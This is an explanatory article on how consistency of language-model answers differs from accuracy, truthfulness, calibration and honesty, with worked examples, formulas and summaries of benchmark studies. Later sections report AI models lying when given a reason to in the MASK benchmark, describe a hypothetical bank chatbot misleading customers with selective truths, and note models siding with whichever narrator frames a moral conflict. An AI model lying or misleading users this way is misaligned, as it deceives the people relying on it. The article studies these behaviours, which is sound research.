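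Published checks suggest that 93% is realistic, though many of them test a somewhat different task, comparing an answer with an answer key. The judge in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* was right about 92% of the time on short answers and 94% on long ones. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), two of the researchers graded 235 responses and agreed in 95.7% of cases. The grades from the model judge, GPT-4o, matched one researcher's in 90.2% of cases and the other's in 86.0%. Comparing two free-form paragraphs is probably harder, because neither is a short reference that shows which point matters.

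The errors are unlikely to be evenly spread. *Narrative Knowledge Weaver* (2026) had a judge grade each answer five times and found that its verdicts differed mostly on borderline or partly correct answers. Taking the majority verdict reduces this random variation, but it can't correct a mistake the judge makes every time, such as overlooking a missing warning. Using several different judges offers some protection. *Where to Look and What to Use* had GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade the same kind of answers. People also graded all 500 responses, and their grades supported the same conclusion as the models' grades.

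### When variety is the aim

High agreement is not always desirable. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026) samples ten possible next steps in a task, groups them by two-way entailment and calculates their semantic entropy, as studies of uncertainty do. But here high entropy is a good result, because it means the model has produced different ideas rather than ten rewordings of one. *Intent Factored Generation* also uses its version of semantic entropy to measure diversity.

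Whether variation is a fault depends on the request. Someone who asks twice for a name for a new café has no reason to expect the same name. Many requests call for both invention and fact. If a user asks twice for a short story about Marie Curie's first Nobel Prize, the plot and dialogue may change, but the year should be 1903 both times unless the user has asked for an alternative history. A fair test would compare only the stories' claims about real events, which requires a judge that can separate fact from invention within a single paragraph.

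## How consistency differs from accuracy

Suppose a test has 100 questions, each written in five wordings. Model A answers 80 of the questions correctly under every wording. For each of the other 20, it gives the same wrong answer under all five wordings. Model B answers every question correctly under four of the wordings and incorrectly under the fifth. Model C always answers "1912", which is never correct.

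Accuracy is the share of answers that match an answer key. Models A and B each give 400 correct answers out of 500, so both have an accuracy of 80%. They differ in strict accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly under every wording, and in best-case accuracy, the share answered correctly under at least one. They also differ in pairwise agreement, the share of pairs of wordings that get the same answer. For each question, Model B's answers match in only six of the ten pairs.

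| Model | Accuracy | Strict accuracy | Best-case accuracy | Agreement between pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 100% |
| B | 80% | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| C | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

An ordinary test uses one wording per question, so it may not distinguish model A from model B. If B's errors are spread evenly across the five wordings, it gets 20 of the 100 questions wrong under each one and scores exactly 80% on every version of the test.

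A user who asks Model B each question in three wordings and takes the most common answer will always be right, because at most one of the three answers is wrong. Rewording doesn't help Model A's users correct or detect errors, because its wrong answers never change. Model C scores as perfectly consistent but is useless.

### What one measure implies about the other

If every question has a single right answer, a model with perfect accuracy is also perfectly consistent, because answers that all match the key also match each other. But perfect consistency, which models A and C both have, is compatible with any accuracy from 0 to 100%.

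Inconsistency is more informative about accuracy than consistency is, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. When a question has only one right answer, a model's accuracy on it can't exceed the share of its answers in the largest matching group. In the earlier example of ten answers in groups of 6, 3 and 1, at most 60% can be right, and working this out doesn't require an answer key.

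High accuracy guarantees less consistency than one might expect. Let a be the accuracy over all wordings, k the number of wordings and N the number of questions. The model then gives Nk(1 − a) wrong answers. Each of them can spoil the record of only one question, so at most Nk(1 − a) questions contain an error. Dividing by N gives

strict accuracy ≥ 1 − k(1 − a)

On the 100-question test, a model with 98% accuracy gives ten wrong answers out of 500. Its strict accuracy is 90% if those errors fall on ten different questions and 98% if they fall on only two. With ten wordings instead of five, the guaranteed minimum drops from 90% to 80%. At 80% accuracy over five wordings, the minimum is zero, as with Model B. Best-case accuracy has a similar upper limit of ka, since each right answer can add only one question to the total.

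Adding wordings can never raise strict accuracy or lower best-case accuracy. Suppose a model answers certain questions with one of two dates, and each wording has a 50% chance of producing the right one. With two wordings per question, its strict accuracy on these questions is 25% and its best-case accuracy is 75%. With eight, the same model scores 0.4% and 99.6%. Studies that use different numbers of wordings are therefore hard to compare on either measure.

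### A consistency score with a floor

Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, in *How Often Are Errors in Natural Language Reasoning Due to Paraphrastic Variability?*, published in 2024, proposed a score that shows exactly how accuracy limits consistency. It is the chance that a model's answers to two wordings of a problem are either both right or both wrong:

P = E[θ²] + E[(1 − θ)²] = 1 − 2E[θ(1 − θ)]

Here θ is the share of a problem's wordings that the model gets right, and E is the average over all problems. For Model A, θ is always 1 or 0, so P is 1. For Model B, θ is always 0.8, so P is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. This is higher than the 60% in the table because the formula also counts each wording paired with itself, and those pairs always agree.

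Model B has the lowest score possible at its accuracy. For a given overall accuracy A, P is lowest when every problem has the same θ, which gives a minimum of

1 − 2A(1 − A)

The minimum consistency score rises with accuracy, from 0.50 at 50% accuracy to 0.68 at 80% and about 0.90 at 95%. A score of 0.90 is therefore well above the minimum for a model with 80% accuracy, but about the lowest possible for one with 95%.

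To correct for this, Srikanth and colleagues split the variance in correctness into two parts. One is the variation between problems, because some are harder than others, and the other is the variation between wordings of the same problem. The share that comes from wording is

(1 − P) / (2A(1 − A))

The share of variance due to wording is 0 for Model A and 1 for Model B. When P = 0.90, wording accounts for 27% of the variance if the model's accuracy is 75%, and 56% if its accuracy is 90%.

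The researchers applied the score to 1,000 everyday reasoning problems, for which people wrote 7,782 paraphrases. In one problem, a woman throws a bowling ball and the hypothesis is that she is getting a strike. The model's task is to decide whether a strike becomes more or less likely given that the ball falls in the gutter first. The paraphrases could add small details as long as the right answer stayed the same, so "The man got a discount" could become "The man saved 10% with a coupon".

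The most accurate model, a version of RoBERTa trained for the task, scored around 0.9, and none of the models combined high accuracy with high consistency. The models, which ranged from simple word counters to a version of GPT-3, are now old. RoBERTa was more consistent on machine-written paraphrases than on human ones in three of the four sets of problems, probably because the human paraphrases varied more. Most tests now use machine-written paraphrases, so they may overstate consistency.

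### Steady scores and changing answers

Faghih and colleagues measured the strict and best-case accuracy of 13 models, using the filtered paraphrases described earlier. Four of the models were from OpenAI, two were small Llama models and seven were Qwen models, all with deterministic decoding. The study used 1,129 questions from SimpleQA, 511 from TruthfulQA, 989 from GSM8K and 152 from MATH-500. For the factual questions, four language models graded each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. A grade counted only if at least three of the four graders agreed, including both OpenAI graders.

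Average accuracy hardly depended on the wording. Averaging over all wordings instead of using the original one typically changed it by 0 to 5 percentage points, and never by more than 7.3. Grades on individual questions were much less stable. For up to 23% of questions, the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade across the wordings. In up to 47% of the sets of paraphrases, at least two answers got different grades.

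Both findings can be true because gains and losses cancel out. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 got 38.3% of the original questions right. When each question was scored by its most common grade across wordings, the figure was 38.4%. But under that scoring, GPT-4.1 lost 11.3% of the questions it first got right (4.3% of the total) and gained 7.2% of the rest (4.4% of the total). Comparing only the two accuracy figures would suggest that wording made no difference.

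The table gives the results for three of the models. "Grade changed" is the share of questions for which the grade for the original wording differed from the most common grade.

| Model and test | Original wording | Average over wordings | Strict accuracy | Best-case accuracy | Grade changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 73.7% | 58.5% | 85.7% | 9.1% |
| GPT-4o, TruthfulQA | 56.6% | 55.8% | 40.2% | 72.2% | 16.4% |
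| Qwen3 32B, TruthfulQA | 65.2% | 61.3% | 44.1% | 75.5% | 13.7% |
| GPT-4.1, SimpleQA | 38.3% | 37.4% | 25.0% | 49.2% | 13.9% |
| GPT-4o, SimpleQA | 19.8% | 17.4% | 7.6% | 31.0% | 19.1% |
| Qwen3 32B, SimpleQA | 4.2% | 4.0% | 1.6% | 8.7% | 15.0% |

GPT-4.1 answered about three-quarters of the TruthfulQA questions correctly in their original wording, but the share it answered correctly in every wording was well under two-thirds. When it got the original wrong, it answered at least one paraphrase correctly 44.8% of the time. The newest models in the study date from 2025, so these percentages are not estimates for the leading systems of late 2026.

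A model's grade on a question can change between wordings without the model gaining or losing a correct answer. GPT-4o declined to answer more than half of the SimpleQA questions, and its grade changed on 19.1% of the questions. The flip rates that Faghih and colleagues report imply that only about 9 of those 19 percentage points involve gaining or losing a correct answer. In the rest, the model gave a wrong answer under one wording and declined under another, which is still inconsistent but less alarming than losing a correct answer.

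Faghih and colleagues interpret best-case accuracy as knowledge that a model has but doesn't always retrieve. They argue that nobody names the capital of France by luck, because there are thousands of cities to choose from. This argument works for open questions but is weaker when a question has only two or three plausible answers, because a model that guesses under each of several wordings will probably be right at least once. An experiment could separate guessing from retrieval by sending one wording as many times as there were paraphrases, with random sampling, and checking how much of the gain remains. Faghih and colleagues treat repeated sampling as a complementary test and didn't run this comparison.

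Errors in the test also widen the gap between strict and best-case accuracy, because a single grading error, or a single paraphrase that changes the question's meaning, can change the result for a whole question. Measured strict accuracy is therefore likely to be too low and best-case accuracy too high, even when average accuracy is about right.

The gap between the two was widest for models of middling accuracy and narrower for the strongest. Faghih and colleagues suggest that stronger models retrieve their knowledge more reliably, but part of the narrowing is arithmetic. When accuracy is near 0% or 100%, few questions can have a mix of right and wrong answers. The finding that larger models and models that reason before answering are more consistent may therefore partly reflect their higher accuracy. With reasoning switched on, Qwen3 32B's strict accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 44.1% to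 69.8%, but its ordinary accuracy also rose, from 65.2% to 81.8%. This comparison is rough because the results with reasoning cover 275 questions rather than 388.

The answers may also have changed because the models had seen the test questions in training and memorised answers to the published wording. All 13 models scored 3.3 to 6.4 points lower on average across the GSM8K wordings than on the originals. Memorisation could explain this drop, but so could paraphrases that drifted from the original meaning. Faghih and colleagues point out that memorisation can't fully explain the changing answers, because models correctly answered many paraphrases of questions they had got wrong in the original wording.

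The team also tried to draw out the knowledge that best-case accuracy suggests models have. Each model wrote several paraphrases of a SimpleQA question, then answered with all of them in context. The share of correct answers rose for six of seven models. GPT-4.1's, for example, rose from 39.4% to 41.8%. For some models, the effect was mainly that they attempted more questions. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3%, but its incorrect answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 19% to 15%.

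### When two wrong answers count as agreement

A model's answers to a question can change with the wording even when its grade does not. A hypothetical Model D, like Model A, is right under every wording of 80 questions, but it gives five different wrong answers to each of the other 20. Its accuracy, strict accuracy and best-case accuracy are all 80%, and its grade on each question never changes, so it scores the same as Model A on every measure based on right and wrong. But only 80% of its pairs of answers agree, compared with 100% for Model A.

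This isn't a problem for Srikanth and colleagues, because their tasks have only two options, so two wrong answers must be the same. For free-text answers, their score is only an upper limit on agreement. Faghih and colleagues measured the size of the problem in mathematics by counting disagreements in two ways, first when the answers were graded differently and then when the numbers given were different. The table shows how often two randomly chosen wordings of a MATH-500 question led to different results.

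| Model | Accuracy on original wording | Different grade | Different number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 30.0% | 11% | 45% |
| GPT-3.5 | 44.8% | 13% | 35% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 3% | 5% |

Llama-3 8B's grades are slightly more consistent than GPT-3.5's, but its answers are clearly less consistent. Three-quarters of its disagreements are between two wrong numbers, which receive the same grade. The two measures differ little for GPT-4.1 because it makes few errors. Comparing grades therefore overstates consistency most for weak models, and would also overstate it for a strong model on a hard enough test.

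Faghih and colleagues give no such second count for the factual tests, where wrong answers are often more common. On SimpleQA, GPT-4.1-mini got 79.9% of the original questions wrong, and its grade changed on only 6.9%, the lowest figure among the four OpenAI models. The grades don't show whether it repeated the same wrong names and dates or produced new ones each time. The model whose grade changed least often was Qwen-2.5 7B, at 1.8% of questions, and it had declined to answer 97% of them.

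The same weakness affects *RoParQ* (Choi, 2025), a benchmark of multiple-choice questions with its own consistency score. Choi took questions from four older tests and had Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each write a paraphrase, which made three wordings per question. Each wording appeared with the options in eight different orders, so a model gave 24 answers per question. Choi then kept only the questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered inconsistently, meaning that it was right under all eight orders for one or two of the wordings but not for all three. This left 3,134 questions on general knowledge and 7,140 on mathematics.

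For each question, the score uses a model's accuracy under each of the three wordings and takes the standard deviation of the three figures, a measure of their spread. It then averages the spread over all questions and converts it to a logarithm:

score = −log₂(average standard deviation)

Because of the minus sign, a higher score is better, and each additional point means half the spread. On general knowledge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 3.43 (an average spread of 9 percentage points) and Llama-3.1-8B scored 2.19 (22 percentage points).

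If the correct answer is A, a model that picks B under one wording and D under another has zero accuracy under both. The spread in accuracy across wordings is therefore zero, and the two choices count as consistent. A model that is always wrong has no spread on any question, so its score is infinite. The score also doesn't reflect inconsistency that affects all wordings equally. For example, if the order of the options determines whether a model is right, and it is right under half the orders for every wording, the spread is again zero.

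Even random guessing scores fairly well, although it is about as inconsistent as a model can be. A program that picks one of five options at random for each of the 24 prompts will have accuracies that cluster closely around 20%, so its expected score is about 3.0 or 3.3, depending on which of the two usual formulas for the standard deviation is used. That is higher than the scores of Llama-3.1-8B (1.92, with 73.8% accuracy) and Mistral-7B (2.73, with 34.4% accuracy) on the mathematics questions, which also have five options.

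The comparison is unfair to Llama-3.1-8B, since Choi selected questions that it answered inconsistently. But the selection doesn't explain why guessing would also score higher than Mistral-7B. The score is more meaningful for models that are nearly always right, because they make too few errors for their answers to vary much. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 5.16 on mathematics with 95.9% accuracy. Choi also found that the score and accuracy can move in opposite directions. For example, training raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on mathematics but lowered its accuracy.

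### How the two vary across models and languages

A measure that compares the answers themselves avoids this problem. Campese and Lauriola used one in *Exploring Coherence of LLMs in Multilingual Question Answering*, a 2026 study from Amazon and the University of Trento. They took 1,000 factual questions from two public collections and had language models write variations in English, Italian, German, Chinese, Japanese and Vietnamese. A check of 300 English and Italian variations found that about 95% were equivalent to the original question. They then gave the questions to 11 openly available models and calculated the average similarity between the embeddings of a model's answers to variations of the same question, which they call semantic coherence. A separate model graded each answer against the key.

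| Model | Accuracy, all languages | Coherence, all languages | Accuracy, English | Coherence, English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 21.5 | 45.4 | 20.2 | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 28.9 | 38.6 | 24.0 | 44.0 |
| Apertus 70B | 31.5 | 51.6 | 30.7 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3 80B | 35.1 | 49.1 | 39.3 | 57.2 |
| Qwen3 235B | 41.3 | 46.1 | 47.0 | 55.0 |

More accurate models tended to be more coherent, but the relationship was loose. Campese and Lauriola report a correlation of 0.39 across all languages and 0.64 in English. The averages in their main table give lower correlations, about 0.26 and 0.55. With only 11 models, both pairs of figures are uncertain, but neither suggests that one measure could replace the other.

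The exceptions are large. Qwen3 235B was the most accurate model in the study but was less coherent than the smaller Qwen3 80B, both overall and in English. Apertus 8B was the least accurate but almost as coherent overall as Qwen3 235B. Exceptions also occur between languages within a single model. Qwen3 80B was more coherent in Chinese than in English (59.1 against 57.2) but less accurate (29.9% against 39.3%).

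Coherence measures similarity on its own scale, so a value of 50 doesn't mean that half of the answers agree. It may also partly reflect style, since a model that writes long explanations could score differently from one that answers in a word, even if both always give the same fact. For the Qwen3 models, Campese and Lauriola also counted how many of nine wordings in each language got a correct answer. For many questions the count was between one and eight, and they conclude, like Faghih and colleagues, that the models often have the necessary knowledge but don't use it every time.

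Accuracy isn't defined for questions that have no answer key. *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (2026) gave more than thirty multilingual models multiple-choice questions of this kind, about values, and varied the order and labelling of the options. Larger instruction-trained models were more consistent overall, but consistency depended heavily on the question. On some questions, every model gave the same answer under every variation, while on others the answers were split. An average over questions would hide that difference, just as average accuracy hides changes in individual answers.

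### Whether crude grading explains the variation

Some of the variation that researchers attribute to wording comes from the way they grade answers. Earlier studies reported large effects. In one, by Sclar and colleagues (2023), changes of format moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of this sensitivity is an artefact of grading. Researchers often grade multiple-choice tests by checking which option the model gives the highest probability, ignoring its written reply, and grade free text by extracting the answer with a fixed rule. Both methods can mark a correct reply as wrong because it has an unexpected form.

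The researchers tested seven models on six benchmarks, using 12 templates for the instructions around each question. They graded the answers once with the usual rules and once with a language model as judge. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under the usual rules, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of four openly available models also became much more stable, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

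The instability came from bad rules, not from rule-based scoring in general. On the MATH benchmark, where the program simplified each formula before comparing it with the answer key, rankings were as stable as under the model judge. Model judges can also introduce variation. Gemini 2.0 Flash's accuracy on ARC-Challenge had a standard deviation of 2 points when it judged its own answers, but only 0.5 points when GPT-4o-mini judged them.

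The objection is convincing for average scores, which are what Hua and colleagues measured. Individual answers may still be unstable, because Model B can have the same accuracy under every wording and yet change its answer to every question. Some individual answers did change in their own study, in which people graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions and varied with the template for the other 27%.

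Hua and colleagues present the 73% as evidence that templates matter little, and agreement across 12 templates is a demanding test. But the figure for ARC-Challenge was 86%, which means correctness changed on 7 of the 50 questions, even though the average accuracy of Gemma-2, the model that gave the answers, had varied by only half a point. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very difficult science questions, correctness changed on 24 of 50. People graded the answers, so a crude scoring rule cannot explain these changes.

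The objection also has less force against Faghih and colleagues, because they reworded the questions themselves, while Hua and colleagues changed only the instructions and format around them. Faghih and colleagues also used model judges for the factual questions and, for the mathematical ones, counted equivalent forms such as 0.25 and 1/4 as the same answer. Their results can still contain grading errors, but not the kind that inflated Gemma-2's variation from half a point to 28 points.

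The human grades in *Flaw or Artifact?* have the limitation described above, because they too mark answers only as right or wrong. Correctness was steadiest on SimpleQA, where it never changed for 88% of the questions. The answers came from GPT-4.1-mini, which got only about 16% right when Faghih and colleagues gave it SimpleQA questions. Most of the 88% are therefore probably questions that the model got wrong every time, and it may have given a different wrong answer under each template.

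## How consistency differs from truthfulness and factuality

Researchers check a model's consistency by comparing its answers only with one another. To judge truthfulness, factuality, honesty or calibration, they compare the answers with something else, such as the world, a reliable source, the model's beliefs or its record of right and wrong answers.

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define truthfulness and honesty as conditions on every statement S that a system makes.

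- Truthful: if the system states S, then S is true.
- Honest: if the system states S, then it believes S.

They call a system "undeluded" if everything it believes is true. A system that is both honest and undeluded must be truthful, because it states only what it believes and believes only what is true. An honest system with false beliefs will state falsehoods without lying. No real system is always right, so in practice they call one truthful if it rarely states falsehoods.

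*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) applies the idea to single answers, counting an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false. A model could get a perfect score by always answering "No comment", so the researchers also judged whether answers were informative. The best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. For a person with internet access, the figures were 94% truthful and 87% both truthful and informative.

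Factuality is how well the factual claims in an answer agree with the world or with reliable sources. It can be scored claim by claim, so an answer with nine true claims and one false one could get 90%. The same answer fails Lin and colleagues' truthfulness test because it asserts a falsehood.

Calibration concerns confidence. A model is calibrated if, of the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% are right. Pres and colleagues describe a test in which a model first states its chance of answering a question correctly and then answers it many times. The tester compares the stated chance with the share of correct answers, using a proper scoring rule, which gives the best expected score to whoever states the real probability. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, describe one such rule, the Brier score, as a payment. Someone who states a probability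 x receives 1 − (1 − x)² if the claim is true and 1 − x² if it is false. If the real probability is p, the expected payment is

1 − p(1 − x)² − (1 − p)x²

The slope of this curve is 2(p − x), so the average score is highest at x = p. A model that is right 70% of the time scores 0.79 on average if its stated confidence is 70%, but only 0.70 if its stated confidence is 100%.

Pres and colleagues treat calibration as a form of self-consistency because a model that states its confidence is describing its own behaviour. But they acknowledge that testing calibration requires an outside source of correct answers, which comparing a model's answers with each other does not. A model can also be calibrated while giving inconsistent answers. If it answers 1903 half the time and 1911 the other half, each time with 50% confidence, it is perfectly calibrated as long as one of the dates is right.

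| Property | What the tester compares | A model that always replies "No comment" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | answers with an answer key | scores zero |
| Truthfulness | assertions with the world | passes |
| Factuality | claims with the world or a reliable source | makes no claims to check |
| Honesty | assertions with the model's beliefs | passes |
| Calibration | stated confidence with the share of right answers | states no confidence to check |
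| Consistency | answers with one another | passes |

### What a contradiction proves

If two answers contradict each other, at least one is false. Both may be false unless one is the strict negation of the other. Answers that agree may both be true or both be false.

Counting contradictions gives a minimum error rate for a whole test. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each in two wordings, and contradicts itself on 20 of them. Then at least 20 of its 200 answers, or 10%, are false. This follows only if the two wordings mean the same thing, the judge has read the answers correctly, and the facts haven't changed between the two answers, as they might for "Who is the prime minister?"

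A perfectly truthful model never contradicts itself, because true statements are always compatible. It could still be inconsistent by answering a question under one wording and declining to answer under another, as GPT-4o often did on SimpleQA. An honest model, however, can contradict itself if its beliefs conflict or change with the wording.

The table shows four possible outcomes for a question from TruthfulQA, "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?", and a paraphrase of it. In 2021, GPT-3 gave the false answer about arthritis. The other answers are illustrations.

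| Case | First answer | Second answer | Contradiction? | False answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent and true | It doesn't cause arthritis. | You won't get arthritis from it. | no | 0 |
| Consistent and false | You may develop arthritis. | It can give you arthritis. | no | 2 |
| Inconsistent, one true | It doesn't cause arthritis. | It can give you arthritis. | yes | 1 |
| Different, both true | It doesn't cause arthritis. | The joints make a popping sound. | no | 0 |

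Comparing a model's two answers to the same question reveals an error only when one is true and the other false, and even then it doesn't show which one is true. If both answers repeat the same misconception, the comparison doesn't reveal it.

Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA to provoke such misconceptions. They call a false answer an imitative falsehood if it is likely in the model's training text. People repeat the claim about arthritis in many different phrasings, so a model trained on their text may repeat it however the user phrases the question. In 2021, larger models were generally less truthful on the test, and Lin and colleagues attribute this to larger models being better at imitating human text. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) that still larger models later reversed the trend.

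Lin and colleagues also paraphrased the questions and found that the scores did not change substantially. They took this as evidence that the models' false answers came from learned misconceptions and not just from odd phrasing. But individual answers can change even when the average score stays about the same. Faghih and colleagues found that at least one paraphrase led GPT-4.1 to a correct answer on just under half of the TruthfulQA questions it first got wrong, while none did on the rest.

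### How true answers can mislead

Two true answers can differ because they include different facts. This is harmless in the knuckle example, but it can also mislead. Suppose a savings account pays 5% interest for three months and 1% after that. A bank's chatbot tells one customer that the account pays 5% from the first day. It tells another, who says she is comparing long-term accounts, that the rate falls to 1% after three months. Both statements are true, but if the first customer leaves his money in the account for a year, he will earn 2% instead of the 5% he expects.

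The chatbot meets the definition of truthfulness above, which Evans and colleagues call narrow. They also describe a broad version, which requires a system to be clear, informative, and well calibrated, and to avoid misleading people with true statements. They want systems to meet the broad standard but recommend enforcing the narrow one first, because "misleading" is hard to define precisely enough for a rule.

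Conversation makes it easier to mislead people with selective truths. Evans and colleagues observe that everyone who reads an article sees the same words, so an expert can expose a falsehood that would fool a beginner. A chatbot could tell the expert the truth and give the falsehood only to the beginner. Selective truths are even harder to expose, because someone who sees both conversations will find no false statement in either.

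Evans and colleagues suggest that users ask follow-up questions, such as whether a trusted third party would judge the statement misleading. For this remedy to work, the first customer would have to be suspicious enough to ask. Comparing the bank's answers to different customers could reveal the problem without anyone being suspicious, provided that the test is whether the answers give the same practical advice, rather than whether they avoid contradiction. But a bank that told every customer only about the 5% would pass this test while misleading them all.

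### "Factual consistency" of summaries

In summarisation research, "factual consistency" means that a summary agrees with its source text. Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, trained a model to detect conflicts between the two. They made its training examples by altering sentences from source documents according to fixed rules.

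A factually consistent summary can still be false if its source is wrong. The Golden Gate Bridge opened in 1937, so if a news article says it opened in 1932, a summary that repeats that date is consistent with the article but false. Correcting the date would make the summary true but inconsistent with the article. *A Survey on Neural Abstractive Summarization Methods and Factual Consistency of Summarization* (2022) uses the term "factual correctness" for agreement with outside knowledge, and notes that an article with incorrect facts can have a perfectly consistent summary.

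Pres and colleagues use "factual consistency" differently, for agreement among a model's answers to different questions. Some methods for checking summaries also ask the same question twice, which is a likely cause of confusion. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, answer the same questions using a summary and then its source, and compare the answers. This tests whether two texts agree, not whether one model's answers are consistent with each other. The comparison with a source also runs in only one direction, since everything in a summary should follow from the source, but a summary has to leave things out.

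### Questions with no agreed answer

An evaluator can test a model's consistency on a question that has no undisputed answer, such as "Is euthanasia morally acceptable?", by checking whether it answers yes under one wording and no under another. Some philosophers hold that moral claims are neither true nor false, and on their view this contradiction wouldn't prove that either answer is false. The contradiction would still be a fault in an adviser, because nobody can follow both answers. A model that sets out the main positions each time, without choosing between them, is consistent.

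Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) ran a large early test of consistency in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?* They used GPT-4 to generate about 8,000 questions, including paraphrases and translations, on more than 300 topics. These included controversial topics, such as euthanasia, and uncontroversial ones, such as national parks. They read all the English paraphrases and removed three of the 657 on controversial topics because the meaning had changed. They tested models including GPT-4o, Llama 2 and Llama 3 in up to four languages, and gave the controversial American questions to 165 people.

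They compared answers across paraphrases, across translations, between multiple-choice and open-ended versions of a question, and between related questions on one topic. For each set of questions, they calculated a central distribution of support and opposition and measured the answers' average distance from it. A score of 0 means no variation, and about 0.46 means complete reversals between support and opposition. The table gives the results for related questions on a topic. The base model is Llama 3 before its developers trained it to follow instructions.

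| | Average | Most consistent topic | Least consistent topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.29 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3 base model | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 |

Llama 3 scored 0 on women's rights and about 0.4 on euthanasia. It was more than twice as consistent on uncontroversial topics as on controversial ones, while GPT-4o was about 17% more consistent. Moore and colleagues conclude that the large models were at least as consistent as people, within topics and across paraphrases.

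Some variation within a topic is reasonable, because related questions are not always equivalent. Someone may consider euthanasia wrong and still want it to be legal. The comparison with people also favours the models, because a person's answer counted as full support or full opposition, while a model's answer counted as a set of probabilities. A person who switches sides under a paraphrase therefore gets the maximum inconsistency score, while a model whose support falls from 60% to 40% scores only about 0.07, even though its most likely answer has also changed. This scoring may also explain part of the base model's lead, because a model that stays near 50% on every question will look consistent.

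Other studies from 2024 were less favourable. *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance* (2026) reviews work on political questionnaires and cites Haller and colleagues, who found that some paraphrases reversed a model's decision. It also cites Ceron and colleagues, who found larger models more robust than smaller ones but still sensitive to wording, especially when an edit reversed a statement's meaning.

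*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that models' moral judgments depend much more on the narrator's point of view than on superficial wording. It reports 129,156 judgments of personal conflicts by GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B. Superficial changes reversed 7.5% of the verdicts, which is within the range of sampling noise, since verdicts changed 4% to 13% of the time even when the text stayed the same. Retelling the same events from another point of view reversed 24.3%. The reversals were concentrated in morally ambiguous cases.

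A change of narrator could justify a different verdict, because people tend to leave out facts that make them look bad, and a careful judge would be more sceptical of whoever is telling the story. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found the opposite tendency in a model that sided with the narrator from both perspectives in 45.3% of cases on a test called ELEPHANT. Further training on moral arguments made the model's verdicts more stable when the researchers reordered the material, but it still sided with both narrators in 44.0% of cases. It also accepted the user's framing slightly more often (7.5%, up from 5.2%). A model can therefore become more consistent under one kind of change but not another.

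*Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) reports that models' moral positions also shift under negation, depending on whether the question is "should they?" or "should they not?" These questions aren't strict negations of each other if the second means "should they refrain?" When an action is permitted but not required, the right answer to both may be no, although answering yes to both is a contradiction. A test that forces a yes or no and counts every pair of matching answers as an error would therefore overstate the inconsistency. The study also warns that forced choices can make a model appear to endorse something it has not endorsed.

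Some disagreement between moral answers might come from switching between ethical theories. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) tests this by instructing models to reason as utilitarians, deontologists or virtue ethicists, and reports significant inconsistency even within a single theory. But the researchers slightly varied the moral tensions in the questions as well as the style, so some of the changes in the answers may be justified.

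Moore and colleagues also mention simulating a social media platform, where consistent opinions would defeat the purpose because the model has to speak for many users with different views.

### Whether an inconsistent model believes anything

A model can be honest only if it has beliefs to report. If it gives a different answer to each wording of a question, it isn't clear which answer, if any, it believes. At least three explanations are possible. The model may have no belief on the matter, or its belief may change with the wording. It may also have a stable belief that it doesn't always state, which is the only one of the three that could involve lying.

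Ren and colleagues make consistency part of their definition of belief. Each of the 1,500 examples in their benchmark gives a model a reason to lie about a fact, for instance in a press statement. Separately, they ask the model about the same fact three times in neutral terms, with two further indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. If the neutral answers agree, they count as the model's belief, and a contradictory answer under pressure counts as a lie. If they don't agree, the model counts as having "no belief". Among ten well-known models released by early 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in the smallest share of examples (26.6%) and Grok 2 in the largest (63.0%).

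The honesty score is one minus the share of lies. A model that answered at random would rarely have a belief to contradict, so it could score close to 100%. Ren and colleagues also report the cases without a lie in separate categories, which would expose such a model. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). If the smaller models more often lacked a stable answer, their honesty scores would be higher as a result, which could explain part of the negative correlation.

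Ren and colleagues infer a model's beliefs from its answers. Herrmann and Levinstein instead look inside the model, because they doubt that behaviour alone can reveal stable beliefs. One tool for this is a probe, a separate program that reads the model's internal numbers as it processes a sentence and predicts whether the model represents the sentence as true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four conditions that such a representation must meet to count as a belief. Each can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

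1. Accuracy. The representation should be mostly right about settled facts that the model could be expected to know. Otherwise it would not help to explain the model's success.
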